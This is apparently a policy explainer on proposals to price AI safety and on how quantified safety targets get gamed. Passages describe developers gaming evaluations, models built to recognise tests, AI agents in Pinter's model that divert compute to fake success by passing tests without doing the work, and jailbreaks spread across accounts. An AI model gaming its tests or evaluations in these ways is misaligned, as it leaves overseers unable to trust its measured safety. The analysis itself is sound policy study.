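# Turning AI safety measures into tradable units, and how quantified targets get gamed

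## What a tradable safety unit is and why targets distort measures

A tradable safety unit is a counted quantity that represents some amount of AI safety or AI risk and that a company can hold, buy and sell. Nobody can measure safety directly, so every such unit relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, such as computing time, a test score or an auditor's grade. Most proposals for these units are modeled on environmental policy, where governments have made firms pay for pollution by the tonne. The units also share a problem that an economist and a psychologist described separately in the 1970s. Once money or punishment depends on a proxy, people find ways to change the proxy that don't improve what it represents, or that make it worse.

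### Why anyone would put a price on safety

The argument for tradable safety units starts from externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in a transaction. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the damage from its smoke will burn more coal than it would if it had to pay for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes the same problem in AI. When a system lets someone make intimate images of a real person without consent, the price of the system does not include the harm to the victim. Companies have least reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace.

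Lawsuits could make AI developers pay for harm after it happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) opens with seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. But a court has to trace the harm to a design choice, and several parties share the responsibility: the model's developer, whoever built an application on it, whoever deployed that application, and the user. As an article in Lawfare points out, defendants also can't pay more than they have, and the victims bear the remaining losses. A company worth $100 billion would lose no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one.

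An anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, summed this up as "privatized profits but socialized harms". But the respondent also noted that people who work at one AI company are in danger from the recklessness of all the others.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model around that complication. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but a lab that speeds up counts only its own third of the danger it adds. Arriving early also makes a lab more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main case, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of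 catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, this would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6 percent. The inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan offers them as illustration, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size. The model leaves out the public's losses and the customers' benefits.

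A perfectly set charge would make each lab bear all the danger its speed adds. Gan's figures imply that this alone would close 61 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 80 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. The rest of the gap comes from the prize, which a charge that only matched the danger would leave in place.

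Markets arguably already reward some safety without any new unit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells a language model to other firms, whose costs rise when the model causes accidents. In this setting, the provider gains from safety work even if accidents don't affect its own reputation. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) observe in *AI Governance through Markets* that uncertainty about risk deters large companies from adopting AI, and they look to insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors to supply the pressure. These incentives work best when the harm reaches a paying customer, which the person in a faked image is not. Even customers may have no safer alternative, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), since nearly all generative systems produce false output and competition between them does not eliminate the resulting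 cost.

### Permits, credits and indices

A town with 200 street-parking spaces could print 200 permits, hand them out and let residents sell them. Someone who gives up a car could then sell their permit to someone who has just bought a car. The price of a permit can change, but no more than 200 cars can park on the street. This is a cap-and-trade system, in which an authority fixes the total and trading determines who uses it. The European Union has limited carbon emissions this way since 2005. According to *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. They then tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47 percent, though other changes in European industry may account for part of that fall.

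A baseline-and-credit scheme has no fixed total. For example, an electricity company might expect a household to use 300 units of power in August and pay for every unit below that. If the household uses 250, it earns 50 credits. The whole payment depends on the baseline of 300, which is an estimate of what the household would have used without the scheme. If the family had already booked a month abroad, the company has paid for a reduction that would have happened anyway. Total consumption can also still rise as new households move in.

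An index is a score that combines several measures using chosen weights. A hotel with 9 for cleanliness, 5 for location and 7 for breakfast gets 7.5 overall if cleanliness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Different weights could change how hotels rank against each other. An index can guide guests or embarrass hotels that score badly, but a hotel cannot sell part of its score to another hotel. To bring an index into a market, an authority has to attach it to something tradable, for instance by requiring firms with poor scores to hold more permits for the same activity.

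### What a unit needs before anyone can trade it

Traders need to know what they are buying, that it exists, that it is limited, that the seller has the right to sell it, and that one unit is as good as another. An hour of AI chip time comes close to meeting all five conditions, but safety does not.

| Requirement | What it asks | An hour of chip time | The safety of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable | People can put a number on it, on an agreed scale | Data centres already meter it | No agreed scale exists |
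| Verifiable | An outsider can check the number | Logs and bills help | Outsiders see little, and no standard audit exists |
| Scarce | A limit on supply gives it a price | A cap can create the limit | A cap can create the limit, once there is something to cap |
| Owned | The law settles who holds it and who may sell it | The buyer of the time is known | Several parties shape each outcome |
| Fungible | One unit counts the same as any other | Roughly, after adjusting for the type of chip | One kind of protection does not replace another |

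Governments can create ownership and scarcity by law, as they did for the right to emit carbon dioxide, which was previously neither owned nor scarce. Measurement, verification and fungibility are harder, because declaring two safeguards equivalent by law does not make them equally effective.

Current company practice is far from producing tradable safety units. Most leading developers have published frameworks saying which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia grades its models from 1 to 5. Cohere, a Canadian developer, grades the likelihood and severity of harm from low to very high, and xAI sets thresholds on public tests of dangerous abilities. There is no established way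 to convert a 3 at one company into a "high" at another. There are also still few external checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks.

Safety also means different things depending on whether a unit measures a model, a developer, or the world. Model safety concerns how one system behaves. Developer safety concerns a company's security, internal controls, and release decisions. World safety concerns the total danger from everyone's AI, which is what the public cares about. A unit can record real progress in a model or a company without making the world much safer.

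A model can pass every test while its developer runs a stronger one internally, and leading companies do have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Making each model safe also does not make the world safe. If applications in health care, finance and education all run on one model, a single fault affects all of them, and models from separate developers may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. A hundred credits for a hundred applications built on the same model might therefore represent only one safeguard.

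In Gan's calculations, the link between a developer's own safety and the world's is even weaker. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals only reduce the share of computing they spend on such research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. Gan also considers a case where all three labs raise the share of computing they give to safety from 5 to 25 percent. A unit that measured this share would record a fivefold improvement, but the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

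### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Central banks could not set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they began trying to control it through the money supply, which they thought they could steer. Money can be counted in several ways, from cash alone to cash plus various bank deposits. Each country tended to choose the count that had, until then, moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom explained part of it, but Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, was struck that the damage seemed worst for the counts that countries had picked as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

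In the later *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deep analysis. He compares it with the Lucas critique, an economic idea from about the same time, which holds that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so relations that held under the old rules stop holding. Goodhart adds that an authority that has set a target wants to report success, and may ignore manipulation it sees by the people it regulates. Designers of safety units could easily miss this risk.

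Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had made the same point earlier. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent and Campbell's as the first, although the statement of his that people usually cite dates from 1979. Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on the number, and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes improved their statistics in a way that made justice worse. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some they had not committed.

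The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's slogan is stronger than Goodhart's claim. Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities. After 1975 a central bank could still count money accurately, but the count no longer predicted income. Similarly, an AI safety test could still accurately record how a model does on the test but no longer predict how the model behaves in use. Campbell's law is a matter of degree, and it also covers harm to the underlying activity, which Goodhart's sentence does not mention. Strathern's wording leaves out the degree. Read literally, it implies that any safety unit will stop being a good measure once it becomes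 a target, so designing one would be pointless.

The older versions of Goodhart's law make the damage depend on how much pressure is put on the measure, so better design could limit it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that people use the term so loosely that its meaning is unclear, and they distinguish four mechanisms behind it. They think the importance of each depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized, which is why they consider the problem especially serious for AI. Carbon trading suggests that the choice of proxy matters too. Inspectors can measure emissions at a smokestack, and that measure has supported a market for two decades. Offset credits, which rest on estimated baselines, have a much poorer reputation.

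### Where things stand in December 2026

No market in AI safety units appears to be operating, and the existing schemes are only proposals. Christoph asks readers to "imagine" a system of permits for computing power, weighted by risk, and concedes that "compute is not harm". Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, call for research into and adoption of market-based incentives, but their aim is efficiency: cheaper access for academics and small companies, and less energy use. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, which would pass extreme AI risk to investors, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues think a large enough accident might create a market for such bonds. Some firms sell insurance against AI risks, but a policy prices one customer's losses and doesn't create a common unit that others could trade.

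Official policy relies instead on internal controls and audits. On September 29, 2026, the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US President. It asks each company to have internal controls, a team that checks they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. It also doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find, so even if every company complied fully, a market might still have no public number to trade on.

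## Choosing the instrument: permits, credits, surcharges, bonds and certificates

Anyone who sets up a market in AI safety has to supply a missing measurement, and the choice of instrument determines which one. A permit requires a grade before a developer trains a model, while a bond requires agreement after a disaster that the event qualifies under the bond's terms. The proposals also differ in who loses when the measurement is wrong.

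### Permits for computing power

Christoph's permits would cover training runs, the long computing jobs in which developers build a model. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes based on the amount of computing and other signs of what the model could do. It would limit the total computing for those runs over some period and auction permits measured in units of computing. Any developer planning a high-stakes run would have to hold enough permits to cover it.

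The number of permits a developer needs depends on its risk weight, a multiplier that independent evaluators help to set. A developer with a weight of 1.0 needs one permit per unit of computing, while one with strong safeguards might need only half a permit per unit. The permit price would rise when more developers wanted to train large models, and fall when the regulator issued more permits or evaluators assigned lower weights.

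Suppose the cap is 100 weighted units and four developers hold 25 permits each, all with a weight of 1.0, so each can run 25 units of computing. Evaluators then cut one developer's weight to 0.5. Its 25 permits now cover 50 units, and the industry total rises from 100 to 125. If the developer really has halved the danger of each unit, its 50 units are as dangerous as its original 25, and the cap still limits total danger as intended. If it has only learned to pass the evaluation, the official total is still 100 weighted units, but the true total is 125. If all four developers do the same, the true total is 200. An inspector counting chips would find no violation, because every developer is still within its permits.

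The developer could also keep running 25 units, which now takes 12.5 permits, and sell the other 12.5. A buyer with a weight of 1.0 could then run 12.5 extra units because someone else gamed an evaluation.

The lower a model's weight already is, the more computing a developer gains by cutting it further. With 25 permits, going from 1.0 to 0.9 gains about 3 units of computing, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 gains 125. A minimum weight of 0.5 would keep total computing within twice the cap, however badly the evaluations failed, but developers would then gain nothing by making their models safer than that. Christoph's outline has no minimum weight, and it assumes that danger rises in proportion to computing. If doubling a training run more than doubles its danger, even an honestly measured weight of 0.5 allows too much computing.

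Christoph lists different problems. Regulators might struggle to say which runs are high-stakes, developers might split a large job into pieces below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private companies. To enforce the cap, Christoph suggests random audits and escalating penalties, which would make cheating cost more than complying. That should work against hidden computing, which leaves traces in logs and bills, but it would do less about an overly favorable evaluation, because the records would be accurate even though the grade was wrong. Christoph argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. The example partly supports this, since 200 units is still a limit, but without a floor on the weights there might be no limit.

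Bornstein and Bedi propose "AI Allowances" for inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer people. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would damage research. Every year, a governing body would distribute allowances to companies that use more than a set amount of computing. The allowances would be free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if charged. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their limits.

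A company's allowance is the amount of computing it does, times a benchmark for how much electricity each unit of computing should use, times an assistance factor. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could lower it for a company that had broken the rules or behaved like a monopolist. If two companies each do 100 units of computing and the benchmark is one unit of electricity for each, both receive 100 allowances. A company that uses 80 units of electricity can sell 20 allowances, and one that uses 125 has to buy 25.

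Bornstein and Bedi prove that, in their model, a company uses less computing when it can sell the units it doesn't use. A company that uses x units has a performance loss of 1/x^k, and each unit costs it a, so its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can sell an unused unit for b, using that unit effectively costs a + b, and the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing drops from 10 units to about 7.

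The proof treats the company's allowance as fixed, but the allocation formula makes it depend on output. A company that computes more this year may therefore get a bigger allowance later, which offsets part of the cost of the extra computing. The formula also sets no overall total, so the supposed cap could grow with the industry unless the governing body tightened the benchmark fast enough.

None of this measures danger, so an efficient company with a dangerous model would still have allowances to sell. The proposal's safety argument is indirect. It rests on the worry that nobody could govern a handful of companies that controlled the most advanced AI, and on the expectation that cheaper access would bring in competitors. But competition can also make companies careless. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of this problem by Ethan Bueno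 de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn.

### Surcharges on risky queries

A surcharge can apply to a single question, whereas permits price a whole year's computing. Under a scheme called Risk Tokens, the company running a model would use automatic classifiers to judge each request and answer, and would charge much more for anything close to, say, making a toxin. A general question about protein folding would cost the normal amount. The company sets the price and the customer pays it. This puts a price on risk but doesn't create a tradable unit, because the customer has nothing to resell.

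The surcharge mainly targets jailbreaking, in which someone tries many phrasings until one gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 200 attempts at 2 cents each, or $4 in total. If every suspicious attempt cost 5 percent more than the one before, the same attack would cost nearly $7,000. A biologist whose work set off the classifier ten times would pay 25 cents. But if the attacker spread the 200 attempts over 20 accounts, the bill would fall to about $5, so the surcharge depends on identifying users as well as suspicious requests.

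The scheme's author concedes that checking every request adds cost and delay, and that flat-rate subscriptions don't charge per request. High prices could also limit some kinds of research to rich institutions, though grants might help the others. People who run a model on their own computers would pay no surcharge. A more ambitious version would price the model's internal activity instead of its words. When the author proposed this, tracing that activity took a few hours of human work even for a short prompt.

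A company can also refuse a dangerous request, which stops rich attackers as well as poor ones. The surcharge would then apply only to borderline requests, and the company would earn extra money from each one it called risky.

Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention a simpler charge, a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. This removes the need to predict harm, but someone would still have to decide whether any had occurred. Bonds have the same problem, with much more money at stake.

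### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

AI Frontiers models its catastrophe bonds on those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond and hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's written definition, some or all of the money goes to pay for the damage. If not, the investors get it back. Developers might want this protection against lawsuits, and regulators could make it a condition of a licence.

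The coupon would have a basic rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a score for each developer's safety practices. This index does not exist yet, but AI Frontiers expects an industry group or standards body to build it from the work of organisations that already test AI models for dangerous abilities. Daniel Reti, who co-wrote the proposal, has a commercial interest in such work. According to his AI Frontiers author profile, he is chief executive of Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk.

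AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, enough to cover that loss and earn them four to six times as much on top. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half a percent of a $100 billion disaster. AI Frontiers calls this a starting point and says the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

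The incentive to be safe would also start small. If a perfect score cut the coupon from 14 percent to 10 percent for a developer with $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year. By AI Frontiers' own account, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so they would hardly notice the saving.

The designers must also choose a trigger, the event that releases the money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system on its own gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would pay victims sooner, but it is hard to know which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. A third option is to base the trigger on total losses across the industry. This avoids arguments over blame but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all the others. AI Frontiers suggests a combination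 in which a measurable event freezes the money and a court later releases it.

Investors may not want the bonds. An AI disaster would probably hit technology shares as well, so they could lose twice, although AI Frontiers points out that they could bet against those shares. They would also have little historical data to base a price on, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge of insuring AI risks. Under the original proposal, a lack of buyers would be treated as a sign that the danger was higher than developers had assumed, but it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats catastrophe bonds as only one option for the most extreme risks, alongside an insurer jointly owned by the developers, special liability rules and government guarantees.

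*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for misbehaviour by today's AI systems, such as exploiting a loophole in instructions or repeatedly giving confident wrong answers. Each developer would write its own trigger. Auditors would rate how predictable the system was and how much good or harm it was likely to do, and investors would set the price.

Their model compares the bond with a safe investment. Let p be the chance that the trigger goes off and investors lose everything. Let r be what a dollar in the safe investment pays back, R what a dollar in the bond pays back if the trigger does not go off, and a how strongly investors dislike risk. The market is in equilibrium when (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar). If a is 1 and the safe investment earns 4 percent, investors want about 8 percent from a bond with a 2 percent chance of total loss, and about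 27 percent from one with a 10 percent chance. A developer would therefore raise money more cheaply if it made its system safer or, in most cases, easier to predict.

Papyshev and colleagues also expect investors to punish a developer whose trigger is too narrow or too vague, but in their model investors would accept a lower return for a narrower trigger, because they lose money only when it goes off. A developer could therefore cut its costs by defining disaster so narrowly that the bond almost never paid out, leaving the people it harmed to bear the loss. The auditors would have to mark the bond down for its narrow trigger, even though that trigger would make it a safer investment.

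### Tax credits for safety work

A tax credit pays for effort, so nobody has to measure danger. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out a credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests in AI security research and responsible development. The government would issue the credit and fix its value by law. According to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), a company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year and published its findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of research that count, including data privacy, governance and making AI systems follow human values.

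The baseline here is the previous year's spending, which would reward a company whose research budget was going to grow anyway. On its own, this baseline would also reward uneven spending. A company that alternated between $50 million and $150 million a year would qualify every other year, while one that spent a steady $100 million never would.

Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that tax credits can lead AI companies to spend more on safety even if they don't need the money. Drug companies were also rich when the US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, but they had little reason to work on rare diseases. A tax credit shifted some of their spending to these diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for them in the decades that followed. Arbel sees a similar lack of incentive at OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team and gave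 it 1 to 2 percent.

But it is fairly easy to check whether a drug treats a rare disease. Arbel accepts that it is hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and calls this the most serious objection. Arbel replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so scheming to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But without diverting anything, a company could carry on with the research it had already planned, call more of it safety and collect a quarter of the cost.

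Arbel would also reward customers with an "AI Safety Usage Credit," which might take 10 percent off the price of AI services that had passed a safety certification. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek the certificate, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet American energy standards. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) adds a penalty, under which the government would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Both ideas require the measurement that a research credit avoids, because someone has to decide which systems and developers are safe.

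Arbel suggests a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard for companies that care more about status than tax, arguing that nobody can reliably fake prestige. But Arbel also notes that scores on safety tests often rise with a model's capability, so a company might top the leaderboard just by building a more capable model.

### Certificates for good outcomes

Impact certificates are a way to pay for results. *Impact Markets* explains that they work like venture capital for charity. Someone with an idea, such as a new way to test AI models for deception, sells shares in the project to investors to fund the work. If the project succeeds, a charitable foundation buys the shares, and the investors make a profit. The share price therefore depends on how much investors think a foundation will pay later.

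The foundation benefits because it pays only for what worked. If one project in a hundred succeeds, it can pay a hundred times as much for that one and nothing for the rest without changing its average spending. Investors, rather than the foundation, guess which projects are promising.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* sets out the main objection. Suppose a project with a $1 million budget has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $20 million of harm. On average it does $5 million of harm, so nobody should fund it. But investors don't have to pay for the damage, so its certificates will be worth $10 million if it does good and nothing if it does harm. That averages $5 million, five times the budget. Investors would find the project even more attractive if the possible good and the possible harm were both larger.

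Supporters reply that buyers can pay according to a project's expected value. A foundation would estimate the value a well-informed person would have predicted before the project began, and would never pay more than that, however well the project turned out. The gamble's certificates would then be worthless even if it succeeded by luck.

This works only if investors believe that every buyer will be so disciplined, because they need just one who isn't. In the example, investors will still fund the project if they see at least a 20 percent chance of finding a careless buyer. An organised market makes it easier for investors to advance the money, although, as supporters point out, anyone with money and an audience can already reward whatever they like after the fact. The market may also attract the wrong projects, because those that depend on it may be the ones that careful funders turned down.

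Impact certificates are hard to apply to AI safety. A technique for understanding models might also help companies build more dangerous ones, and the harm might appear years after a foundation had paid for the certificate. The foundation could avoid the wait by judging the project on its prospects, but it would then be paying for a forecast instead of results, which is close to what an ordinary grant already does. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* extends its objection to the work of building impact markets, and recommends that people who build them accept money only in advance.

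### What markets already reward

These instruments are worth the trouble only if ordinary competition doesn't make companies safe enough. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing power to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for real work and diverts the rest to something that only looks like success, such as passing a software test without writing the software. It values both the firm's profit and its own score. When agents everywhere divert more, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which draws agents back to real work, so prices limit diversion without any regulator.

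Shared danger weakens this effect. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common disaster more likely, which would destroy part of the firms' income but leave the agents' scores intact. As the danger grows, real work becomes less rewarding relative to the score, so agents divert more. With one set of numbers, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either 3 percent or 87 percent of their computing.

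Each firm also ignores what its own investment adds to the common danger. In the simplest version of the model, firms install too much AI, and a small cut by all of them would leave people better off. A charge on computing could bring about that cut, but its effect depends on which industry pays. In an example with two industries, agents divert 61 percent of the computing in one and 0.25 percent in the other. A small charge on the first industry helps, but a charge on the second does harm because that industry's output makes real work in the first more valuable. The same charge on both achieves about three-quarters of the gain from charging only the first. This suggests that a flat charge may be safer than one that uses risk weights based on bad measurements.

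Pinter finds that more checking of AI agents doesn't always help. When every firm checks more, production and wages rise, and real work becomes less profitable for the agents. Moving money from new computing into checking does help. By contrast, a risk-weighted permit lets firms with better safeguards use more computing.

To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked four language models for plausible inputs, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 percent of computing and that the chance of a common disaster in a year is 0.1 to 1.3 percent. These are guesses, and Pinter says the low diversion was largely an input to the exercise. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 percent.

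*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* deals with smaller failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot that gives bad legal advice. The firms that use an AI model bear the cost of its accidents, and competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The model's provider may spend too little because it has to bargain with each customer over fees, so it captures only part of the benefit that its safety work brings to all of them.

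Who should receive a subsidy depends on whether customers do their own safety training. If they do, they cut back when the provider does more, and the total can stay the same. In that case, a tax credit for the provider would change who does the work without improving safety. If customers do none, the same credit raises safety. Fines for accidents raise safety in both cases and cost the government nothing, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes, so it gives no reason to expect companies to pay to prevent a disaster that would harm everyone.

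Only two of the instruments below rely mainly on quantities that a company already meters or records in its accounts, and neither instrument measures safety.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who holds it or pays | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph's risk-weighted permits | A regulator | Developers training high-stakes models | Computing used in training, and how dangerous each developer's models are |
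| Bornstein and Bedi's AI Allowances | A governing body | Companies running AI models on a large scale | Computing and electricity used to answer users |
| Surcharge on risky queries | The company running the model | The customer | How dangerous each request is, and who is making it |
| AI Frontiers' catastrophe bonds | A separate company that the developer sets up | Investors hold the bond, the developer pays the coupon | The developer's safety practices, the chance of a disaster, and whether one has happened |
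| Papyshev and colleagues' AI risk bonds | The developer | Investors | The system's likely effects, its predictability, and whether the trigger has gone off |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's research credit | The government | Developers | Spending above last year's, and whether the research counts as safety |
| Arbel's usage credit | The government | Customers of certified AI services | Whether a system is safe enough to certify |
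| Impact certificates | The people running a project | Investors, then a foundation | The good and harm the project did, or what a well-informed person would have expected |

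## Choosing what to count

A safety unit could count the computing power that goes into an AI system, what the system can do, how it behaves in tests, how likely it is to cause a disaster, or the harm it has already done. Computing power and capability indicate how much damage a system could do if its safeguards failed, not how safe it is, so a regulator would want less of them. A limit on capability therefore tempts companies to make their systems look weaker than they are, whereas a safety test tempts them to exaggerate how safe their systems are.

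| What to count | How well people can measure it | How closely it tracks safety | How a company could change it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Well, from meters and bills | Loosely, and less so as algorithms improve | Use better algorithms, or relabel the work |
| Capability | Fairly well, though companies' figures are hard to compare | It shows what a system could do, and not what it will do | Worsen its pretraining loss, which costs almost nothing, or test the finished model in a weak setup |
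| Safety test scores | Easily | Partly, since many scores rise with general capability | Train for the test, or build a model that recognises it |
| Estimated risk | Nobody can check the estimate | Perfectly, if the estimate is right | Change an assumption |
| Realised harm | Well for common harms, hardly at all for catastrophes | Closely for common harms only | Look for less harm, or report less |

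### Computing power

Computing power was a natural first choice because data centres already meter it. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers around the world largely assumed more capable AI would come from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models bring extra safety duties.

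By late 2026, many of the most capable models fell below that threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan explained that better algorithms had done more for capability in recent years than bigger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25.

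A fixed cap on computing therefore loosens over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, and Christoph's regulator keeps issuing permits for 100 units. After three years, those permits would allow models that would have needed 800 units at the start, without anyone breaking a rule. The regulator could halve the cap each year to compensate, but it would still have to measure capability to know that halving was right.

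A limit on a company's total computing is harder to get around than a limit on the size of one training run. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and later stages of training. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing a company uses to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting all computing would be the most robust rule, but would leave a company no spare computing for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists computing allocation as one of three kinds of figures that the company publishes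 about itself, though an outsider would still have to verify them.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

If better algorithms make computing power a poor guide to capability, a regulator could try to measure capability itself. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to do that, focusing on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw language model predicts text it has not seen.

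*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's pretraining loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a 50 percent chance, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 10 percent, the loss is 2.3. The average over a large body of text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model would get that score by giving every correct token a 37 percent chance. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored 0.761, which corresponds to 47 percent.

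In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using loss as a shared measure across the industry. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

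Loss has advantages for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the riskier later stages of training begin. It also doesn't approach its limit as quickly as an ordinary test score does. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent.

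The proposal was also urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732. If the recent pace continued, its successors would reach 0.7 within three months.

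*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four drawbacks that Pachocki concedes. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare. Nobody can infer from a loss of 0.7 whether a model can, say, break into a power grid. The figure doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so the room left for progress is also unknown.

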